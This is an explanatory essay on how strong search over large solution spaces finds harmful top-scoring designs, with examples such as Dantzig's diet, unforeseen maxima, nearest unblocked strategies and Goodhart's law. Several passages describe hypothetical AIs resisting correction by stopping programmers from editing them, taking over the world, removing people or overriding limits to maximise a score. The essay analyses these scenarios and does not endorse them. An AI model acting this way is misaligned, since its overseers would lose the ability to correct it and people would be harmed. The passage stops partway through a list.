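# Brute-Force Search over Large Solution Spaces and the Harmful Outcomes People Fail to Foresee

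## Solution spaces, search and the argument in outline

Brute-force search, the simplest way to solve a problem by computer, generates every possible candidate, checks each one and keeps the best. It requires no insight into the problem and cannot miss the best candidate, provided that someone has defined "best" as a quantity the computer can calculate. The danger, which faster search methods share, is that when there are far more candidates than anyone could look through, the search may select one that the people who set it up would have rejected on sight. Writers on AI safety often make this argument because developers build AI systems by searching very large spaces, but it applies equally to other searches, including those for everyday tasks such as buying groceries.

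### A shopping list with 25 choices

Suppose a household wants to eat for a week on little money. The shop sells 25 items, each in one size, and the household decides yes or no on each item. A candidate is a complete set of 25 decisions, and the *solution space* is the set of all candidates. Each item doubles the number of candidates, so there are 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, including the one where the household buys nothing.

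A computer can rank these lists only by a measurable quantity, called the *score*, U. Suppose the household picks dry weight per dollar, which is the weight of the basket without its water, divided by its price. This sounds sensible, since dry food fills people up and money is short. But the household cares about the *true value*, V, which is how good a list is by the household's own standards, including taste, nutrition and nobody falling ill. Nobody has a formula for V. The two letters follow Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, a wiki entry on goals whose highest-scoring option is one the designer never considered.

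Among ordinary lists, U and V mostly rise together. Swapping lemonade for lentils, for example, improves both. But suppose five of the 25 items are salt, vinegar, pepper, baking soda and tea, and salt is the cheapest item in the shop per dry gram. Then the highest-scoring list contains only salt, because the score is an average over the money spent and adding any other item lowers it. A household that tried to live on that list would seriously harm itself within days.

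The *harmful tail* is the set of rare candidates whose true value is extremely low. Here it includes the 31 lists that contain only items from those five, which make up fewer than one list in a million. People can easily miss such rare candidates when they judge a system by its typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the same concern about AI assistants, because developers usually train them for good average performance, which may do little to control the chance of a rare and catastrophic suggestion.

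*Search pressure* is how strongly a process selects for score. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed measuring it in bits as log₂(N/k), where N is the number of candidates in the whole space and k is the number that score at least as well as the one the search returned. Drawing a thousand lists at random and keeping the best exerts about 10 bits of pressure. A search that returns the salt has found the single best of 2²⁵ candidates, which is 25 bits.

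Reading all 33 million lists first, at one per second without sleep, would take the household about 388 days, which is miserable but conceivable. Even a small shop might stock 300 items, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible lists. A machine checking a billion billion lists every second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10³⁵ of them, a negligible fraction. People can rule out whole classes of list without reading them, such as lists with no real food, but only classes they have thought of.

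People search large spaces because excellent candidates are rare. Yudkowsky uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which has on the order of 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no rearrangement of those atoms is a car, and most of those that do run are worse than the Corolla. A tiny fraction would be faster, safer and more economical, but they are too rare to find by guessing.

### Dantzig's diet

Something similar to the salt list happened to George Dantzig, the mathematician who devised the simplex method for linear programming, a technique for finding the best amounts of many things within set limits. Dantzig (1990) recalled in *The Diet Problem* that when his doctor told him to lose weight in the early 1950s, he decided to let a computer at the RAND Corporation choose his meals. He supplied data on more than 500 foods and capped the diet at 1,500 calories a day. His aim was to maximise the feeling of being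 full, which he measured as the weight of each food minus the weight of its water.

The first diet looked odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all of it counted as filling food. He struck vinegar off the list. The next day, the optimal diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit the brine out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped the cubes at three. The next diet included two pounds of bran a day, and once he had limited the bran, the one after that included two pounds of blackstrap molasses.

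He told this as a comic story decades later, and his program differs from the shopping list in that it set amounts rather than yes-or-no answers and did not try every combination. The case is still useful because the vinegar and the bouillon had different causes. The vinegar came from a mistake in the data that more careful checking could have removed, while the bouillon came from a limit so obvious to people that nobody had written it down.

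### Five ways of searching

Search methods differ in which candidates they try and in what guides them from one to the next.

Exhaustive search tries everything, and nothing guides it. On the 25-item problem it returns the salt with certainty.

Random sampling also works without guidance, but it covers only as many candidates as the searcher has time to try. A thousand random lists have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of the 31 dangerous ones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers working on them, includes the physicist Mario Krenn's account of starting this way when he wanted new experiments in quantum optics. His program assembled simulated lasers, crystals and beam splitters at random and reported any arrangement with the right kind of entanglement. It then added useful arrangements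 to its stock of parts, which made later draws less random and much more productive.

Hill-climbing starts from one candidate, tries its neighbours (here, the lists that differ by a single item), moves whenever it finds one with a higher score, and stops when there is none. On many problems it gets stuck on a minor peak. The shopping list has no minor peaks, because removing any item that is worse than the basket's average raises the average, and so does adding salt. From any starting list, the climb ends at the packet of salt after fewer than 1,300 checks.

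An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates with a fitness function, copies the high scorers with random changes and often mixes parts of two parents. Like natural selection, on which it is modelled, it has no foresight. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes fitness functions as funnels, with the algorithm breeding from high scorers because their descendants may score higher still. In recent systems, a language model proposes the changes. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), which covers AI-driven research on computer systems, recommends using two models, one to supply new ideas and a faster one to refine existing solutions, because such searches often fail by exploring too much or too little.

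Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, needs quantities it can adjust by small amounts, such as grams of rice, rather than yes-or-no choices. It calculates how a small change to each quantity's current value would affect the score, then shifts all the quantities slightly in the direction that improves it. This lets developers adjust billions of numbers without testing neighbouring solutions one at a time, but the method also favours some solutions over others that score equally well.

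Almost nobody runs a literal brute-force search on a serious design problem. *Design Spaces and How Software Designers Use Them* (2024) reports the computer scientist Fred Brooks's view that systematic search of a design space is a vastly oversimplified picture of how human designers work. Designers often stop at the first acceptable solution, and the space itself changes as the design proceeds, as Dantzig's did each time he limited the amount of a food.

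Brute force is still useful as a limiting case because its answer depends only on the space and the score, not on luck or the starting point. It therefore shows what the score favours when someone pushes it as far as it will go. One commenter on *Optimization* observed that exhaustive search is usually the best method if the effort of searching doesn't count. The size of a space offers little protection, since the hill-climber reaches the salt with less than a 25,000th of the work. But a guided search may settle somewhere that brute force would not, so how closely a real method resembles brute force has to be checked for each method.

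### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument takes a short form.

1. The solution space is too large for anyone to survey.
2. Score and true value part company somewhere in it.
3. Some of the candidates where they part, including harmful ones, score very high.
4. The search is strong enough to reach those candidates.
5. The designers neither foresee them nor catch them before use.

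Therefore the search may return a harmful design that nobody would have chosen.

Some premises are easier to grant than others. The first follows from arithmetic for any problem with a few hundred independent choices. The second is close to a truism, since hardly any score captures everything its designers care about. The argument depends much more on the third. If salt were the most expensive item in the shop, a list of salt alone would be just as dangerous, but it would score badly and no search for high scores would return it. A critic can therefore accept that a score is imperfect and still argue that its errors occur only among low-scoring solutions, where they do no damage. The fourth premise depends on the search method and the budget, and a thousand random draws would very probably have left the household unharmed.

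The fifth premise has two parts, and both must hold. Dantzig did not foresee the vinegar, bouillon, bran or molasses, but he and his wife read each menu before he ate much of anything. Dharna and colleagues describe a case where the check came later. Researchers trained a controller by trial and error to hold plasma steady in a tokamak, a fusion device that confines very hot gas with magnets. The controller succeeded partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, said a human engineer would have known better. The physicists who ran the tokamak asked the team not to do it again in case something broke, so the team retrained the controller without access to those coils. In both cases the designers could recognise the problem once they saw it. That is harder when a design goes wrong only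 in rare circumstances. The Alignment Research Center notes that current methods look for inputs that make an AI system behave catastrophically, and that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

The conclusion is only that a search may lead to harm, which can be true even if most candidates are harmless. In the shopping example, 31 harmful lists out of 33 million were enough because one of them had the best score. The conclusion also doesn't imply that the search is malicious. The hill-climber reaches salt by comparing numbers, and it would reach lentils the same way if they were cheaper per dry gram.

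Not every search ends badly, and a surprising result can be a good one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, notes that an unexpected strategy may satisfy both the formal criterion and the intention behind it. Krenn's program found one such strategy. He had given it the means to produce two pairs of entangled photons and assumed that it could reach at most nine dimensions of entanglement. A week later it had found an arrangement with ten. After several days of discussion with his doctoral adviser, Krenn worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he had never heard of, and physicists have since built on the result. A weaker search would probably have missed this arrangement. But a weaker search can also miss the flaws in a bad score, so the same extra power may produce a result like the packet of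 salt in another problem.

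## The top-scoring design that nobody considered

The second and third premises hold that score and true value diverge somewhere in the solution space, and that some of the harmful candidates there score very high. The packet of salt satisfies both premises, but partly because salt happened to be cheap. Several writers argue that high-scoring disasters are closer to the normal result of maximising an incomplete score than to bad luck of this kind, and a mathematical model supports them under certain conditions.

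### What the designer overlooks

Arbital describes the problem using two sets of options. Π_N contains the options that the designer thinks of when choosing a score U. Going through them, the designer finds that π₁ has the highest expected score, and that π₁ is also good by the designer's own standards, V. It seems to follow that a machine maximising U will do π₁. But the machine searches a larger set, Π_M, which contains π₁ and also an option π₀ that the designer never considered, with

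E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁].

Here E[U | π] is the expected score if the machine carries out π. π₀ is an *unforeseen maximum* if it is worth much less than π₁ as measured by V, or does outright damage. The designer can rank every option in Π_N correctly and still be wrong about what the machine will do.

Arbital's example comes from a talk that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI would be to maximise the gain in compression of its sensory data over time. Compressing data means finding a shorter description that reproduces it, and scientific discoveries often make this possible. For example, an astronomer who has recorded the positions of the planets for years can replace most of those records with a few equations. Schmidhuber therefore expected his goal to produce science and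 art.

In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested a design that would score much better. A device picks a random secret key, encrypts a very regular stream of bits with it, such as a million 1s, shows the machine the result and then reveals the key. Until the key appears, the result looks like noise, and the machine needs about a million bits to record it. Afterwards it needs only the key, the encryption method and a note that the original was a million 1s, which might take a few thousand bits. The machine has gained nearly a million bits of compression while learning nothing of interest, and the device can repeat the process immediately. Here, science and art are π₁ and the device is π₀.

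The exchange is evidence that a capable researcher can miss such an option, but because nobody built this machine, it is little evidence of how often a real search would find one. The option may also be unavailable at first. Arbital uses the term *context disaster* for a case where π₀ isn't among the machine's options during development but becomes available later, for instance after the machine gains capabilities. The designer would then see only good results in testing.

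### Edge instantiation and related terms

An unforeseen maximum could in principle lie anywhere in the space. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim in *Edge instantiation* that for most goals people might try to write down or teach, the maximum lies at an extreme edge of the space and looks weird to us.

His example is a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to give AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful machine would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. Nobody had specified a size for the smiles, so the machine could get the most from a fixed amount of matter by making each one as small as possible.

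A maximiser picks whatever is most extreme on what the score measures, so it returns weird cases far more often than chance would. This problem is different from ambiguity. The word "smile" could cover grins, photographs and cartoon faces, but a machine that picked one of these at random would usually pick something fairly ordinary, though it might surprise people.

*Perverse instantiation* is a broader term, which *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), describes as an AI doing what its programmers asked in a destructive way they did not foresee, because that way satisfies the request best. Bostrom considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote a human value, such as happiness, and has to express it as a goal. An AI asked to make people smile, for example, might act directly on their facial muscles.

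Yudkowsky treats edge instantiation as a special case of the unforeseen maximum, which is in turn a special case of perverse instantiation. In practice the terms overlap, and one reader of the Arbital entry asked whether unforeseen maxima and edge instantiation were distinct. One difference is that predicting an outcome stops it from being an unforeseen maximum, but not from being an edge instantiation. Once Yudkowsky had described the tiny faces, they were no longer unforeseen, but they were still the maximum of Hibbard's goal.

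### Russell's unscored variables

The main reason to expect the maximum at an edge comes from a short remark in Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He observed that when a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

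*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this idea mathematically. In its example, the designer of a system that recommends online content cares about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community wellbeing (D). True value is the sum of the four. The constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100 represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designer scores the system only on A + B.

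A designer who could score all four would set each at 5, for a true value of 20. Suppose instead that the system starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7, and that none of them can fall below zero. The search raises A and B together and lowers C and D equally to make room.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Score (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
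| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Score and true value rise together at first, so anyone watching would conclude that the score works. Then true value falls while the score keeps rising. The last step removes all the remaining diversity and wellbeing to raise the score by 0.14. They disappear only because they take up room that revenue and engagement could use.

The same thing happened with the shopping list. Nutrition costs money and doesn't raise the score, so the search picks a list with no money spent on it. Whatever the prices, the winning list would have contained a single item (barring ties), and that item was salt because salt was the cheapest. If lentils had been cheapest, the household would have had a dull and unbalanced week, but probably not a dangerous one.

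So it matters how bad the extreme is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the search settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. They point out that this need not be a bad result. In the table, the lowest possible value is zero, and true value ends only a little below where it started. But they also show when the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of true value u, however low, complete optimisation of any incomplete score will end at or below u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

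This supports the third premise much better than a story about salt does, but the support depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The model assumes that all the attributes compete for the same limited resources, so that sacrificing any one of them leaves more for the others. That is reasonable for money or screen space, but less reasonable for the colour of a bridge. No colour makes the bridge noticeably cheaper or stronger, so a designer who forgets to score the colour has little reason to expect an extreme one. The model also assumes that the search runs to completion. If it had stopped at the third row of the table, the designer would have been very happy with the result.

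### Why patches fail

People naturally respond to a bad maximum by forbidding it and searching again, but the next result is likely to be bad too, as when Dantzig limited the bran and got molasses. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that whatever made the forbidden design score high usually makes similar designs score high, so the search moves to the highest-scoring one that the new rule doesn't cover.

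If the household forbids the list that contains only salt, the new winner is salt plus whichever other item lowers the average least. If it bans salt altogether, the winner is a single packet of whatever is next cheapest per dry gram, which might be baking soda. With 25 items the household would soon run out of bad options, but most real problems have far more.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, which takes about four buckets of water. But the score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the machine floods the workplace. If the designer foresees this and forbids the machine from moving more than 50 kilograms of material, the machine stays under the limit by building other machines, which build more machines and flood the workplace.

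Arbital tells a longer story about an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that. After each penalty, the AI looks for the nearest plan that avoids it. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing drugs that aren't on the programmers' list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. Eventually it goes back to taking out the garbage, and everyone assumes the problem is over. Then it becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it, and notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

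The story is invented and assumes an AI that pursues a fixed goal while its abilities grow, but it has some real parallels. Arbital notes that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, people often switch to a similar one that barely complies with the law. A reader of the post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gave the example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that generated strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed, it found a similar strategy that the new rules allowed.

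Patching works in some domains. In tic-tac-toe, a designer can ban the centre square and check that no other square does exactly the same job. Chess has too many positions to check, but checkmate defines winning exactly, so nobody needs to patch the score. Arbital's claim is about domains where designers have too many neighbouring options to list and no exact definition of what they want.

Some critics think the examples make the designers look foolish. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* objected that the people who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write fairly general rules and to recognise when they should fix the model instead. The post leaves open whether an AI could learn from enough example patches to work out restrictions that nobody had listed, partly because the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

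In a comment on Arbital's entry, Paul accepted most of the reasoning but thought people probably wouldn't build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions, because that design looks doomed. He took the argument as a reason to choose a different design. Someone replied, suggesting that the real disagreement might be about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options. If they won't, nearest unblocked strategies are much less of a worry.

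Correcting the score repeatedly can also succeed if people do it early enough. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who revises the score at regular intervals can guarantee improvement by scoring, at each revision, the attributes where the same resources would add the most true value. In the content example, this person would score revenue and engagement at the start, when both are scarce, and stop the search once all four attributes reached 5. The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly, wastes no resources and doesn't interfere with the person's ability to revise the score. It is of little use when a search delivers a finished design all at once, unless people inspect the design before using it.

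### Yes-or-no targets

Another fix is to stop rewarding extra water. The designer sets the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so that flooding the workplace can't score higher than filling the cauldron. If the machine were certain of the outcome, the two would tie.

A machine that is uncertain whether its plans will work ranks them by their probability of success, which it can nearly always raise a little. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine filling a cauldron has a 99.9% chance of success, because it might malfunction or something might remove water from the cauldron. Building helpers that keep filling the cauldron raises the chance to 99.99%. The machine will therefore prefer this plan, even though the improvement is worth almost nothing to the person who wanted the water.

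The designer could subtract 0.001 points for each helper, which would outweigh the gain of 0.0009. But this penalty is another patch, and the search would then select for precautions that don't count as helpers.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), a paper on keeping AI agents close to familiar behaviour, cites a more general finding by Cohen and colleagues. They observed that any behaviour that makes maximal long-term reward nearly certain for an agent must include extensive control over threats to the agent's physical integrity, including threats from humans.

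Aiming for an ordinary amount causes a similar problem. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is not obviously true when the scored variables only have to reach normal values. In the post's example, an AI can make 10 widgets in the conventional way, 15 by working efficiently, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. A goal of making as many as possible favours taking over the world, while a goal of making 15 seems to favour efficient work.

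Suppose the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, so that the best possible score is zero. The expected score is then

−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

The second term is zero if the AI makes 15 widgets on average. The first penalizes variance, which measures how widely the number varies around its average. If accidents mean that efficient work produces 13 widgets half the time and 17 the other half, the expected score is −4. A plan that produced 14.9 or 15.1 with equal probability would score −0.01. The post argues that an AI might reduce the variance by building excess capacity, taking over its supply chains or removing people who could get in its way. The mathematics shows that the AI has something to gain from more control even when its target is modest, but not that removing people is the best plan available.

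All this applies to a machine that looks for the best plan. Building one that stops at the first acceptable plan is a separate proposal with its own problems.

### Complex and fragile values

Yudkowsky's argument assumes *complexity of value*, the claim that no short description captures what people care about. He accepts that if human values were simple enough to specify completely, even the most extreme high-scoring strategy would be what people wanted. Arbital compares searching for a simple goal that would capture human values to looking for a 1,000-byte program that prints something close to the text of *Hamlet*. Ordinary vocabulary makes the difficulty easy to miss. "Poisonous" is a single word, but an exact description of which molecules are poisonous would be extremely complicated.

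*Fragility of value* is the further claim that true value falls quickly as outcomes move away from the best one. In the usual examples, something people value is missing entirely. One example is a future that has everything people value except variety, and so repeats one excellent experience forever.

But values can be complex without being fragile. In the content example, even a badly wrong weight does much less damage than a missing attribute. The ideal design has a true value of 20. If the designer scores all four attributes but gives wellbeing a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, the highest-scoring design has a true value of 19.98. With a weight of 0.5, it is still 19.4. If the designer leaves wellbeing out, true value falls to 17.3, and it could fall much further under a constraint where pushing wellbeing below zero freed more room for the other three attributes.

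That tolerance depends on a constraint under which each extra unit of an attribute uses up more room than the last. If every unit used the same amount, the search would remove wellbeing completely even at a weight of 0.99. Fragility therefore depends on the available options as well as on human values. Arbital's version concerns every outcome a superintelligence could achieve, and it rests on argument and analogy because nobody can survey those outcomes.

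### Language models as judges

Many of these examples depend on people writing the score by hand, or on the machine learning a crude version of it. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, had made the problem look easier. He was addressing Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

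Barnett's claim was about what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. He argued that people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. A later model that could also handle images and other inputs might serve as an adequate "human value function". On this view, complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn human values from data because nobody can program them by hand. Barnett also expected that AIs in the near future would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs to be unable to understand them.

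A year later he stood by the argument but regretted the wording, which many readers had misunderstood. He wrote that language models usually do what their users mean, and that the older picture of a machine pursuing a flawed goal to its logical extreme fit them poorly.

One reply is that an AI can know what people want without caring about it. *Superintelligence 12* gives Bostrom's version, in which the AI knows what its programmers meant by "smile" but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they meant. This is a serious problem, but it doesn't answer Barnett, who had already set aside whether an AI would care and was asking whether people could obtain a good score at all.

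A stronger reply is Arbital's warning that a large, complicated, learned function can still have its maximum somewhere nobody foresaw, especially once the machine becomes more capable. People check a judge on cases they can think of, which are the options in Π_N. A search over Π_M returns whichever option the judge rates highest, and that rating may be a mistake. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

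GPT-4 would surely have given a low rating to a week of nothing but salt, so its ratings are a far better measure than dry weight per dollar. A household could reasonably have used it to check a few menus. But if a search ranked 2³⁰⁰ lists by GPT-4's ratings, the model's good record on ordinary menus would be weak evidence that the top-ranked list was good.

Barnett anticipated part of this. He thought it unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgement, and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's earlier essays, which had described the task as capturing the judgements a person would make. He may be right about the essays, but how good a judge has to be depends on how it is used. Maximising an average person's verdicts over a very large space of options would also be risky, since people make mistakes about unfamiliar ones too. Barnett's evidence from 2023 and 2024 came mostly from models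 answering questions and following instructions, where the model itself proposes a fairly ordinary plan. It is good evidence that a score no longer has to be crude, but much weaker evidence that such a score would stay reliable under a powerful search for whatever the model rates highest.

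## How selection magnifies errors in the score

One wrong rating among thousands does little damage if people pick a candidate at random. It matters much more once they search for the highest score, because a candidate that the score overrates is more likely to win than one it rates accurately. The effect is easiest to see by splitting the score into two parts:

U = V + E

Here the error E is the amount by which the score U overrates a candidate's true value V. A search draws n candidates at random and returns the one with the highest U. The consequences for the people who ran the search depend on that candidate's V.

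### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a firm must choose one of three projects, each of which will earn nothing. Its analysts estimate the earnings honestly, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $1 million. The firm picks the project with the highest estimate. The highest of three such estimates averages $850,000, so the firm overestimates its earnings by that much on average.

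Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and called the shortfall the expected disappointment. It shrinks when the projects differ in true value, but not quickly. If the true values are $1 million apart, the firm picks the best project 73% of the time and is still disappointed by $540,000 on average. At $3 million apart, it nearly always picks the best project, and the disappointment falls to $70,000. These figures follow Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error that had put the disappointment at less than half the correct figure for projects $1 million apart.

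Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what the firm expected before the analysis, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy. This removes the disappointment but doesn't necessarily change the decision. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the firm had the same expectations of every project, the adjustment moves every estimate the same fraction of the way towards that expectation, so the same project still ranks highest.

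### When a harder search still pays

The curse might seem to be an argument against searching hard, but often it isn't. Suppose V and E are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and are independent, meaning that a candidate's true value tells you nothing about its error. Since each contributes equally to the spread of scores, a candidate with score u has an expected true value of u/2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal variables with mean zero:

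E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

The winner's expected true value is about 1.1 with ten candidates, 2.3 with a thousand, and 3.4 with a million. Only about one random candidate in 3,000 reaches 3.4. The gap between the winner's score and its true value also grows with the search, and at a million candidates the expected score is 6.9, twice the true value. But the people running the search still get a better result by searching harder.

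The first thousand candidates raise true value by 2.3, and the next 999,000 add only 1.1. With a perfect score, the search would have found a candidate with a true value of about 4.9 among the same million, so the errors reduced the value found by roughly 30%.

### Heavy-tailed errors

All this changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Wealth is heavy-tailed, with plenty of people a hundred times richer than average, whereas human height is light-tailed, and nobody is three times as tall as average. Errors in a score can also be heavy-tailed when most are small and a few are enormous, such as the entry in Dantzig's data that listed vinegar as containing no water.

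As an example, V could stay normal while E follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution is also bell-shaped, but doubling the size of an extreme error makes it only about eight times rarer. A candidate could score 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with an ordinary true value and an error of 10. A true value above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates, while an error above 10 occurs about once in 940. So almost every candidate that scores 10 has an ordinary true value and a large error.

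| Candidates tried | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error | Winner's score, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.35 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.03 | 140 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the winner of a search over a million candidates has a very high score but is scarcely better than a candidate drawn at random. The heavy tails cause this fall in true value, not the larger variance of the errors in this example (3 instead of 1). Normal errors with a variance of 3 would still have given a true value of 1.6 at a thousand candidates and 2.4 at a million.

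*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, notes that searching harder stays useful when true value has a heavier tail than the score's error. This may be the case for an investor picking start-ups, because a few companies are worth thousands of times more than the rest and even a crude score might pick them out.

A high correlation between score and true value offers less protection than people might expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective a search can be before heavy-tailed errors make further selection counterproductive. If the correlation is 0.99 across all candidates, they suggest keeping no fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These are rough figures for a simple model, but few real scores come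 close to 0.99995.

### Lost gains and actual harm

In the last row of the table, the winner has a true value of 0.03, so the million evaluations were wasted. The table doesn't show that the result would be disastrous, because if random candidates are harmless, this one is too, on average.

If the error E is independent of the true value V, the winner is on average at least as good as a random draw, however heavy the error's tail, because a higher V can only improve a candidate's chance of winning. Selection does harm only when candidates get high scores at the expense of true value.

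A mild link of this kind isn't enough either. If V and E are normal and related, true value falls as the score rises only when

Cov(V, E) < −Var(V)

and this is the same as saying that score and true value are negatively correlated across all candidates. A designer would probably notice that after checking a few dozen ordinary ones. The dangerous scores are those that track true value among ordinary candidates and work against it near the top.

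The content-recommendation example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell has this pattern. Its score leaves out diversity (C) and wellbeing (D), so the error is

E = U − V = −(C + D)

The error starts at −14, so the score initially understates the system's true value. As the search takes resources away from C and D, the error rises to zero. Once true value has peaked, the score keeps rising only because the error does. This happens without randomness, heavy tails or rare accidents.

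The proof that such a search drives every omitted attribute to its minimum assumes that the attributes share resources and that the score always rises with the attributes it includes. Suppose the search has finished while some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Then the search could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score. This would give a higher score, which contradicts the assumption that the search had finished.

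Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the loss can be unlimited under conditions such as diminishing returns, where the true value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. The search then keeps reducing wellbeing, which people still care about, to gain revenue that is worth almost nothing to them. They also show that the problem disappears if the search has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, but this is hard to enforce when nobody has a list of them.

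Random errors can do harm too if their tails depend on true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the score is unbiased and its error has the same variance for every candidate, but the worst candidates' errors have the heaviest tails. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls without limit. Similarly, if honest investment funds reported their profits with small errors, while fraudulent funds usually reported unremarkable profits but occasionally invented enormous ones, the top of a ranking by reported profit would be full of frauds.

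A small error can be enough to cause harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a goal and an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards it. Reaching the goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the score mistakenly gives M/20 for each step spent in the intermediate state, an agent that maximises its average score will stay there forever and never reach the goal, because M/20 at every step averages more than M once in a long while.

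Going "back to average" can still cause harm if the average is taken over states of the world rather than over actions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two agents that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random. A robot that did this would fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but safe. The other is extremely capable and maximises a random score. It reaches whichever state of the world scores highest, and most possible states are terrible for people compared with the present one.

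Marklund and colleagues argue that a score must contain an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences to keep a sufficiently capable agent out of catastrophic states. They also find that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results. Their conclusions depend on nearly all reachable outcomes being much worse than the status quo. That seems plausible for an agent that can make large changes to the world, but wrong for a program that chooses among recipes.

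### Goodhart's law and its four forms

These effects are all versions of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts an example from French-colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

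David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in reasoning about agents that are part of their environment, explains two of them at some length.

In regressional Goodhart, or the optimizer's curse, the winner is usually worse than its score suggests because the score is an imperfect guide. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a Bayesian adjustment corrects the winner's expected value.

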